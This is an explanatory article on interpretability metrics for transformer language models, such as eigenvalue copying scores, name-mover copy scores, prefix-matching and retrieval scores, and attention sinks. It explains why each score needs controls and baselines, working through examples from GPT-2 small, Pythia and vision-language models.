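# Misleading metrics in interpretability research and the controls that expose them

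## What an interpretability metric measures and what a control adds

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to recover the individual steps that a trained network carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Training sets a network's internal numbers, and a large language model has billions of them, so researchers can seldom tell what a part does by looking at it. Instead, they usually compute a score for the part and offer it as evidence that, say, one component copies words or another tracks grammatical number.

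An interpretability metric is a rule for computing a score that is used as evidence for a claim about a model. Some people who want to judge whether a model is safe may have no other way to check the claim. But a high score can have causes unrelated to the claim. A network with random weights, or a rule that ignores its input, may score just as high. A score therefore means little without a control, which is a comparison with the score we would expect if the claim were false.

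### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The standard architecture is the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in terms of parallel streams, one for each token. A stream begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model looks up in a table. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back.

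This running total is the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the vector after the last layer is the sum of the original embedding and all the components' outputs. A researcher can therefore ask how much any one component contributed to a prediction.

The unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change them. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How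 to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). This is one reason many interpretability scores use logits instead of probabilities.

### One sentence through one attention head

Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's stream to another's. A layer has many heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. The example here follows a single head as the model predicts the next word of "Dealers buy vintage cars and restore vintage". It treats each word as one token and uses hypothetical numbers.

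The head computes a query vector from the stream at the last word, and a key vector from the stream at each word so far, including the last. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides each product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax to get attention weights that sum to 1. For example, "cars" might receive 0.8 and the other six words share the remaining 0.2.

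Each word also has a value vector. The head multiplies every value vector by its word's attention weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an output matrix into the residual stream at the last word. Suppose that attending wholly to "cars" would add 5 to the logit of "cars". At a weight of 0.8 it adds 4. If "cars" and "furniture" had been level before, "cars" is now about 55 times as likely. (This arithmetic leaves out the other six words and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and later layers may still undo the effect.)

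A head that behaves this way is an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came after it. This works only if a head in an earlier layer has already put the information that the previous word was "vintage" into the key at "cars".

Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of a head divides into two parts, which researchers can study separately. The QK circuit, built from the query and key matrices, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, built from the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For a head in the first layer, the full OV circuit is the matrix product

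W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_V the value matrix, W_O the output matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. The product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or some 2.5 billion entries at a vocabulary of 50,000. Each entry is the amount by which full attention to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. In a head that copies, the entries that link tokens to themselves tend to be large, and a copying score is any measure of how far a head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

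Once the attention weight is fixed, a head's effect on the logits depends only on the attended token. So a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the odd phrase "keep … in bay".

The attention head is a convenient unit of analysis, but it may not always be the natural one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a model's weight matrices into simpler subcomponents and found that most subcomponents of the query and key matrices had nonzero weights in every head of the layer. This is weak evidence that some computations run across several heads.

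### Three claims that a number can support

A researcher who reports a score for the head in the example might mean that its weights would copy "cars" if it attended there, that it did attend there on some set of texts, or that the model's answer depends on the head. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A head's weights are enough to show what they could do. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses them to infer a head's operations without running the model. It then compares the inferred operations with the heads' outputs on actual inputs and finds a strong correlation. This comparison is necessary because the weights alone don't show what a head does on those inputs. The OV table doesn't show where the head attends, so a head could have a perfect copying table and still spend nearly all its attention on the first word of every text. Heads beyond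 the first layer also receive vectors that earlier layers have altered, so a table computed from plain embeddings may describe inputs that these heads never get.

To show what the head does on given inputs, the researcher has to run the model and record its activations, the internal values it computes along the way. The prefix-matching score is one such measurement, the average attention a head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. But the prediction may not depend on what the recording shows. If a neighbouring head also adds 4 to the logit of "cars", the model may well predict "cars" with or without the first head. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that an observer can find in the activations from information that the model causally uses. This distinction is easy to miss with attention weights, because they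 are often highest on the tokens a human reader would look at. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call an explanation plausible if it matches human intuition, and stress that a plausible explanation may be unrelated to what drives the model.

Researchers have to intervene to show what the output depends on. They change one part of the model, leave the rest alone, and see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its mean, or its value on another input. If the component was a cause of the behaviour, the behaviour should weaken.

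Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run of the model with the value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter records a value during the first prompt, inserts it at the same place during the second, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Even a well-run intervention supports less than it may seem to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the causal theorist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. The paper's running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations correlate with refusal, an observer can decode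 refusal from that layer, but it does not follow that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested, but this does not show that anyone has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). The counterfactual claim that some change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is stronger still. The ladder starts from observed data, so it does not cover claims based on the weights alone.

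Joshi and colleagues want researchers to first name the estimand, the quantity that would settle the question if it could be computed exactly. They also warn against treating sufficiency as necessity. Patching in one head's output may be enough to produce "Paris", but another head's output might have been enough too. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. To test whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour, researchers insert its values from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not. To test whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, they do the reverse. Either result holds only for the kinds of prompts tested.

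Evidence that a model depends on a head also does not establish what the head does. Ablating a head that copies nothing might still ruin the prediction of "cars", because a later head reads its output and does the copying.

### Confounds, controls and baselines

Suppose the researcher cites the 0.8 attention on "cars" as evidence that the head detects repetition. The head might instead attend to any plural noun, or to whatever is three positions back. Each of these alternatives is a confound, which is something other than the claimed mechanism that would also produce the observed score.

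A control keeps everything the same except the thing claimed to explain the result. Here the researcher could change the first "vintage" to "antique", giving "Dealers buy antique cars and restore vintage". This removes the repetition but keeps the noun and the distances the same. If the weight on "cars" stays at 0.8, repetition was not the reason for it. If the weight drops to 0.1, noun-seeking and distance can't explain the original weight. But a control excludes only the confounds it holds fixed. The head might attend to anything that follows the word "vintage", repeated or not, and to test that the researcher would need a text that keeps the first "vintage" but ends in "antique".

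Activation patching has a built-in control, because whatever the two prompts share stays fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an English prompt about the Colosseum. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language.

A baseline is the score that a simple alternative earns on the same test. For example, a reader might use a written explanation of an attention head to predict whether the head will copy a word in each of 200 passages. If the head copies in 180 of them (90%) and the predictions are right 88% of the time, they are far more accurate than a coin toss, at 50%, but slightly less accurate than a rule that answers "yes" whatever the passage, which scores 90%.

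The explanation does carry information about the head, even though it scores lower than answering "yes" every time. The researcher can show this with a null distribution, which is the spread of scores expected if the claimed mechanism were absent. If the predictions consisted of 180 "yes" and 20 "no" answers, the researcher would shuffle them at random among the passages, compute the score, and repeat a few thousand times. The shuffled scores would average 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and about 99 in 100 of them would lie between 80% and 85%. The explanation's 88% is well outside that range, because 8 of its 20 "no" answers were correct, where shuffling would give 2 on average. On a test with equal numbers of copying and non-copying passages, and the same error rates, the explanation would score about 67% and the constant "yes" would score 50%.

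One way to obtain a null distribution for an interpretability metric is to apply the metric to untrained networks with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this test along with narrower variants, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy.

However, scoring above a null does not change what the metric measures. A trained head may attend to "cars" far more than any random head and still have no effect on the output. The *Dead Salmons* paper treats a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed as an error separate from statistical noise.

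Baselines and null distributions guard against false positives, and a positive control guards against false negatives. A positive control is a case where researchers know the effect exists, such as a small model whose weights they have set by hand so that one head copies. If a copying metric gives that head a low score, the metric is faulty or too insensitive, so its low scores on other heads are no evidence that those heads don't copy.

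## Computing a copying score and reading it correctly

The OV circuit of a trained head has billions of entries, too many for anyone to read. To test whether a head copies, Elhage and colleagues used a single number based on the circuit's eigenvalues. Researchers still use it, usually calling it the "eigenvalue score" or "copying score".

### From the weights to one number

The calculation starts from the full OV circuit, the token-to-token matrix

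M = W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

Each column of M stands for an attended token, and each row for a token whose logit changes.

An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens, v, that M multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue, so that Mv = λv. When λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Elhage and colleagues describe this, very roughly, as a set of tokens that raise one another's probability. The set might be narrow, such as the different capitalisations of one word, or broad, such as all plural words. Most eigenvectors also have negative entries, so there are usually two opposed sets. If one set is plural words and the other is singular words, attending to a plural word would raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular words.

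When λ is negative, the head subtracts the mixture it attends to. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. Each pair amounts to a rotation, so attending to one mixture partly raises a different one.

The score divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes:

score = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + … + |λₙ|)

The magnitude of a + bi is √(a² + b²). The imaginary parts cancel within each conjugate pair, so the numerator is the sum of the real parts. The score is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number, and −1 if every one is a negative real number.

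For a vocabulary of 50,000, M is far too large for a standard eigenvalue routine, but a head with 64 dimensions gives it at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so researchers can work with the 64 × 64 matrix W_V · W_E · W_U · W_O instead. (The software behind the 2021 paper misapplied this kind of shortcut to another quantity, which spoiled one diagram but no copying scores.)

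*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applies the formula to the QK circuits as well as the OV circuits of a model with two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens. One QK circuit has eigenvalues of about −5.2, 2.3 + 1.6i and 2.3 − 1.6i. The real parts add up to −0.6 and the magnitudes to 10.8, so the score is −0.06. Adhikari concludes that the head's attention is relatively neutral overall, but the score is close to zero only because the large negative eigenvalue nearly cancels the positive real parts of the other two. A head with no structure could get the same score.

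Adhikari calls the score the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is a common mistake. If all the eigenvalues were real and equal in magnitude, and 80% of them were positive, the score would be 0.6. If one eigenvalue were 10 and three were −1, the score would be 7/13, or about 0.54, although only a quarter of the eigenvalues are positive.

The score also does not depend on the head's strength. Dividing every entry of M by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged, although the head would then hardly affect any prediction.

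### The trace and the diagonal

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of M is the effect of a token on its own logit, so a positive score means that tokens raise their own logits on average. This average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so a fragment that appears once in a million words counts as much as "the".

*ReDeEP* (2024), which detects false statements in the output of models that answer from retrieved documents, replaces the eigenvalue calculation with an estimate based on the trace. It treats a positive trace as a sign that positive eigenvalues outnumber negative ones. It calibrates the estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which confines the eigenvalues to discs centred on the diagonal entries.

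*ReDeEP* justifies using the trace on the grounds that eigenvalues of large matrices take a lot of computation, but the 64 × 64 shortcut avoids most of it. The trace gives the exact sign of the eigenvalue score, but not its size or the number of positive eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 10 and three of −1, for example, the trace is 7, although most of the eigenvalues are negative. The Gershgorin discs are unlikely to help much, because each disc's radius is the sum of the magnitudes of all the other entries in its row, and a row of M has tens of thousands of entries. The copying head scores from *ReDeEP* and from Elhage and colleagues are therefore different quantities and aren't comparable, despite their similar names.

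### What a random head would score

Elhage and colleagues compared their heads with random matrices to see whether the heads scored above chance. The closest well-understood case is the Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. Its eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive, and many are complex. The theory does not strictly apply to M, which is a product of several matrices, but the eigenvalues of their models' OV circuits at random initialisation looked much the same.

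For a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix, the eigenvalue score averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a random head of this kind would rarely score above 0.07. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a trained one-layer model, each with 64 dimensions, were significantly copying, which is too many to plausibly be chance. Reading through the largest entries of the matrices also led them to conclude that these heads were copying.

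Chance is harder to rule out in smaller heads. Each head in Adhikari's two-head model has only four dimensions, and a random 4 × 4 matrix can easily score 0.4 or −0.4. The model's second QK circuit scores −0.65, which on its own is weak evidence that the head inhibits attention to matching tokens. Adhikari also has evidence about what the heads do from their attention patterns and outputs.

A trained embedding can also widen the spread of scores expected by chance. If a few directions dominate the embedding, a few eigenvalues dominate the score, and those eigenvalues can share a sign by chance. A safer control keeps the trained embedding and unembedding and randomises only the head's own weights.

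Elhage and colleagues also used the score to check their account of induction heads. In a two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive scores for both the OV circuit and the QK circuit, where a positive score indicates matching. The researchers asked whether this was circular, because they had selected these heads for their strong connections to a first-layer head. They answered that a strong connection could have had either sign, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV circuits. This seems right, so the result is a real test of the account.

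### A perfect score without copying

A score can be far above chance and still fail to mean that each token raises its own logit. Here is the matrix M of a hypothetical head with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit of A | −1 | 4 |
| Effect on the logit of B | −2 | 5 |

The trace is 4 and the determinant is (−1 × 5) − (4 × −2) = 3, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 3, the roots of λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0. Both are positive, so the score is (1 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 1.0, the highest possible, even though attending to A lowers A's own logit by 1.

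This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3, point in nearly the same direction. Token A by itself is (1, 0), which equals (2, 1) − (1, 1). The matrix leaves (2, 1) unchanged and triples (1, 1), which gives (2, 1) − (3, 3) = (−1, −2). If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal, but training doesn't force them to be at right angles.

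When A and B are the only tokens, attending to A makes A more likely, because it lowers B's logit by even more than A's. Suppose there is a third token, C, whose logit the head never changes and which has no effect when the head attends to it. The score is still 1.0, but if the three tokens start out equally likely, attending to A cuts A's probability from 33% to 24%.

Elhage and colleagues knew that such matrices exist. They describe positive eigenvalues as evidence that a head is "copying on average", and they say that this isn't proof of copying in every reasonable sense. They also tried other measures. One was to look at the diagonal itself. Another was to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or is at least among the few it raises most. On their models all of these pointed towards copying, but in principle the measures can disagree, as some 2 × 2 matrices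 show:

| Rows of M | Eigenvalue score | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that come top of their own column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4), (−2, 5) | 1.0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (1, 0), (2, 3) | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (1, −10), (10, 1) | 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (−1, −2), (−2, −1) | −0.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The matrix in the bottom row was made by subtracting 2 from every entry of a perfect copier's matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Lowering all logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so this head makes the same predictions as the perfect copier, but its score is −0.5 instead of 1.0. Researchers can avoid this artefact by subtracting each column's average from its entries before they compute the eigenvalues.

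There is also some doubt about what counts as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads copy features of words rather than individual tokens. No formula can settle whether this counts as copying, so researchers have to say which sense they mean.

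### Copying names in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, addressed a narrower question, whether certain heads copy names. They were studying how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, performs indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

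Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

Wang and colleagues patched in activations from prompts with three unrelated names and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly shift the model's output toward the right name and away from the wrong one. At the end of the prompt, these heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads and proposed that they attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. The attention figure is evidence only for the first half of that proposal, so they devised a copy score to test the second.

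To compute a head's copy score, "Interpretability in the Wild" takes the residual stream at a name in a prompt, just after the model's first feed-forward layer (the part of a layer that works on each token separately). It multiplies this by the head's OV matrix, as though the head attended only to that name, then converts the result into logits and checks whether the name is among the top five. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which it is. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%.

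A random guess would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries, so beating chance would show very little. The average head is a better benchmark because it uses the same embedding and unembedding as the name movers. But an average doesn't show how many of the other 141 heads also score 95%. At least some of them copy names, since Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated.

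The result is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The researchers had selected the heads for their effect on the answer, and the copy score measures something else, so their agreement is informative. But the test covers only names, and it uses ranks, so a head that adds 0.1 to the attended name's logit passes as easily as one that adds 10, as long as it adds less to nearly every other token.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, deleted the original embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream after the first feed-forward layer, leaving what that layer had written. The model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later heads evidently make little use of the original embedding. An eigenvalue score that uses W_E would describe inputs that these heads hardly rely on, so McDougall and colleagues replaced W_E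 with the output of the first feed-forward layer for each token.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also uses the copy score, to check whether name mover heads still copy names at different stages of a model's training.

The copy score assumes full attention to one name. You can test copying under the head's actual attention by changing the name and seeing whether the output changes to match. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression* with Pythia, a family of open models saved at points throughout training. Early in training, these models tend to give the wrong answer on Wang and colleagues' task. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32% of prompts.

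Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that made the error worse. They point out that this doesn't show that the heads copy, since a head might raise the repeated name for some less specific reason. So they took the value vectors that these heads compute at the first mention of the repeated name and replaced them with vectors from a prompt that has the other name there, changing nothing else. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution moved away from the original name and towards the substitute. A head that raised the repeated name regardless of its input would not have shown this shift.

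### Heads that copy in reverse

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, including L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), that lower the right name relative to the wrong one. When they flipped the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the test, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. This means the attended name was nearly always among the five tokens that the head lowered most. Wang and colleagues called these negative name mover heads and speculated that they might help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong.

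A negative eigenvalue score suggests that a head subtracts what it attends to. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses the score to classify all the second-layer heads of a small model as negative copying heads. The label is easy to check there because the OV circuits look like the negative of the identity matrix. But the score doesn't show why a head subtracts. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that these may be clearing old information out of the residual stream.

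McDougall and colleagues offered a different explanation for L10H7 after studying it on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. They call this copy suppression. In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, 80% fitted this pattern.

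This explains the puzzling behaviour on the name task, where the name movers copy the right answer and L10H7 lowers it as it would any other copied word. The head looks harmful on that task alone, but it improves the model's predictions on average over ordinary text. The reversed copy score of 98% was correct, but we can't tell from it what the suppression is for.

The evidence from the weights is also good. In the version of M that starts from the first feed-forward layer, 84.7% of vocabulary tokens are among the 10 that the head lowers most when it attends to them. On real text, the figure was 78.2% in cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. These figures are close enough to suggest that the matrix describes what the head does in practice.

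The choice of 10 affects the score, however. In 42% of those cases, the attended token was in the top 10 but was not the token the head lowered most. The token it lowered most was usually closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A stricter test, such as one that counted only the token lowered most, would have given the head a much lower score even though lowering a closely related token is almost the same behavior.

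For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues asked whether the head attends to a token when the model is about to predict it. They used each token's unembedding vector as the query, and for 95.7% of tokens, the head attended most to that same token. One obvious confound was that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might simply attend to tokens that resemble the current one. They repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

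The best-known figure from this work is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what L10H7 does. The researchers calculated this by keeping only the part of the head's output that lowers an attended token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions and compared that with the change from removing the head's direct effect entirely.

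The 76.9% figure depends partly on how the effect is measured. Measured by the absolute change in loss, the share is 45%. Many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, although none keeps as much as L10H7, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect, or 61% after adjustments, so they explained what the head writes better than when it writes.

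A head may also fit several labels. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, classify L10H7 as a negative name mover but note that it also has a high induction score. That score depends only on where a head attends, so it does not show whether the head makes the token it finds more or less likely to be predicted. On repeated sequences of random tokens, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 suppresses the token that induction would predict more than any other head in the model does.

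A head that suppresses a name can also help on the name task, if the name is the wrong one. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin found a head that gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit by about 6. Early in training, when the model does worst, the same head gives that mention less than 1% of its attention and has almost no effect on the logit. A copying score computed from the final weights would not have shown how the head behaved at that stage.

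### A head that seemed to know grammar

Researchers can be tempted to infer more from an OV circuit than whether it copies. Panchal, an undergraduate, described an example in 2026, after training a small character-level transformer on texts by Friedrich Nietzsche and computing the eigenvalue score for each of its 24 heads. One head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35.

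Panchal took this head to be the only candidate for a copying head. The evidence for that is weaker than the gap in scores suggests. Panchal did not report what untrained heads score, and a score of 0.35 would also be far above chance for the random 64 × 64 matrices described earlier. The best of 24 heads will also tend to look good partly because it was selected for its high score. The score supports the claim that this head copies more consistently than the others.

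Panchal then looked at individual entries of the matrix. After a correction for the lengths of the embedding vectors, the quotation mark raised its own logit more than any other character did, at 0.594. Perhaps the head had learned that quotation marks come in pairs. The entries for brackets looked like even stronger evidence of pairing, because attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing bracket by 0.556, while attending to a closing bracket lowered the logit of an opening one.

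A head that pairs quotation marks should attend to a mark that still lacks its partner. In Panchal's test sentences, the head usually attended to the character that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. When Panchal replaced "cat" with "dog" in a sentence, the strongest attention moved from "a" to "o". This is how an induction head behaves, and it has nothing to do with quotation marks.

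A head that completes brackets should attend to the one that is still open. In the string "A (B (C) D", that is the bracket before B. The head gave more attention to the bracket before C, which was already closed. In general, it attended to the most recent opening bracket, whether or not that bracket had been closed. Panchal concluded that the OV circuit could complete brackets but that the QK circuit did not direct the head's attention to the right ones.

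Panchal tested the head on only a handful of hand-written prompts, and on one of them it did not attend to the character that induction predicts. Panchal also acknowledges that the tests only observed attention, and that the conclusions might not hold under stronger tests. The results are still enough to reject both grammatical readings as stated, since even a few clear failures count against a claim that a head tracks open brackets. They are much weaker support for the claim that this is an induction head. Nobody has yet shown that the bracket entries affect the model's predictions.

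### What a copying score allows a researcher to say

Suppose a head in a model's first layer has an eigenvalue score of 0.9, and heads with random weights and the same embedding never score above 0.1. This comparison is evidence that the head's weights raise the logits of the tokens it attends to, on average over the vocabulary. If the head also passes a top-five test on 95% of names, it would copy most names if it attended to them. Neither result shows that the head attends to names, or that the model's answer depends on the head.

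For a head in a later layer, the claim should also specify the input so that someone else can check it, as in "copies names, given the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer." If the claim is only that the head "is a copying head," a reader can't tell which of several formulas the researcher used or whether the head copies the vectors that actually reach it.

A researcher who claims that the head copies names while the model runs needs evidence of where it attends, and preferably a swap like Dahiya and Blondin's, in which the output changes to match the name. A researcher who makes a claim about the head's purpose needs to test it on a wide range of text, because L10H7 seemed to promote wrong answers when tested on the name task alone.

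## Reading scores based on attention

Copying scores don't measure where a head attends. Researchers usually measure that with attention weights, which are easy to collect and plot, and several common scores use only these weights. Such scores don't measure what the head writes, so a head can score highly without affecting the answer, or supply the answer despite a score close to zero.

### Three scores and their values under uniform attention

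The simplest score is raw attention, the weight A(i, j) that a head at token i gives to token j. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of the n tokens it can attend to a weight of 1/n. That is 0.14 in the seven-word sentence about vintage cars and 0.001 in a text of 1,000 tokens, so a weight of 0.05 would be low in the short sentence but 50 times the uniform value in the long text.

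The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head shows the attention pattern of an induction head. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "cars" from "vintage" only because cars are often vintage. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore tested heads on random tokens that repeat, where only the repetition can guide the head. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last one. The score is

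[A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1)

The first term is the attention from the second copy of token 1 to token 2, which followed the first copy. Under uniform attention, the token at position s + i gives a weight of 1/(s + i) to itself and each earlier token. The score is then about 0.69/s, which is 0.028 for s = 25 and 0.0007 for s = 1,000.

Real heads never attend quite uniformly, even before training. Şahin and colleagues found scores as high as 0.076 in an untrained model. When they inserted the output of a trained early layer, which adds information about the previous token to each position, the highest score among the later, still random heads rose to 0.122. A score of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of an induction head.

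The uniform value also helps readers spot odd results. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used essentially the same formula on 1,000 repeated tokens and reported average scores ranging from 0.26 for the heads of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for those of the base version of Mistral-7B, with little spread between heads. These averages are roughly 400 to 800 times the uniform value. If these scores are taken literally, nearly every head in Mistral-7B gives about half its attention to one token out of more than a thousand. That is hard to believe, since heads do many other jobs, and the reported numbers may be on a different scale from the formula. The ranking of the heads may still be sound, because removing the high-scoring ones impaired the models' recall of lists more than removing random ones did.

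Wu and colleagues defined the retrieval score using the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one relevant statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition. An attention head counts as copying an answer token if, while the model generates that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. The score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that the head copies, so a head that copies 6 of 10 tokens scores 0.6.

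In a text of 10,000 tokens, a head with uniform attention and ties broken at random would pick the right token about once in 10,000 tries, so almost any positive score beats chance. But the score ignores the size of the weights. A head scores 1 if it gives the right token 0.02 and every other token less. Another head that gives the right token 0.45 scores 0 if it gives the first token of the text 0.50, even though it gives the right token more than 20 times as much attention as the first head does.

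### The other half of the product

The word "copies" in this definition promises more than the score measures, because the score does not involve the head's output. Before the output matrix, that output is the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention:

output at token i = A(i, 1) · v₁ + A(i, 2) · v₂ + … + A(i, i) · vᵢ

Here v₁ is the value vector of token 1, and so on. A token with a short value vector adds little, however much attention it gets.

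Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a token whose value vector has a norm (length) of 0.1, and 0.3 to a token whose value vector has a norm of 1. The tokens' contributions have norms of 0.07 and 0.30. The first token supplies about 19% of the summed norms (0.07/0.37), but an attention map would show it as the head's main source.

The norms alone are not enough to measure a token's effect either. If the two value vectors are at right angles, the output has a norm of 0.31, and deleting the first token's contribution reduces it to 0.30. If they point in opposite directions, the first token cancels part of the second, and the output's norm is only 0.23. The output matrix can also stretch some directions more than others, so it is safer to compare norms after applying it. Even then, a short vector that points in the right answer's logit direction can matter more than a long one that points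 elsewhere.

### Attention sinks

Lopsided cases like this one are common in real models. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it attends to something even when its output isn't useful. Many heads attend to an attention sink, a token (often the first) that draws a large share of attention whatever the text is about.

Researchers often treat a vision-language model's attention over an image as a record of where the model looked. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks in these models, which receive an image as a long series of tokens alongside the words of a question. They tested ten models on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, with a box drawn around the object each question asks about. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the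 attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens out of 3,300 met this definition, and in the layer where they were strongest, they received 66% of the attention from the question to the image. They depended little on the question, since a generic prompt produced nearly the same sinks.

The next table compares the attention on the sinks with their contribution to the output, for the seven models that had strong sinks. The third column is the norm of the sinks' contribution divided by the norm of the head's whole output. The last column is the cosine between the head's output with and without the sinks, where 1 means that removing the sinks does not change the output's direction.

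| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Sinks' contribution relative to output norm | Cosine with and without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
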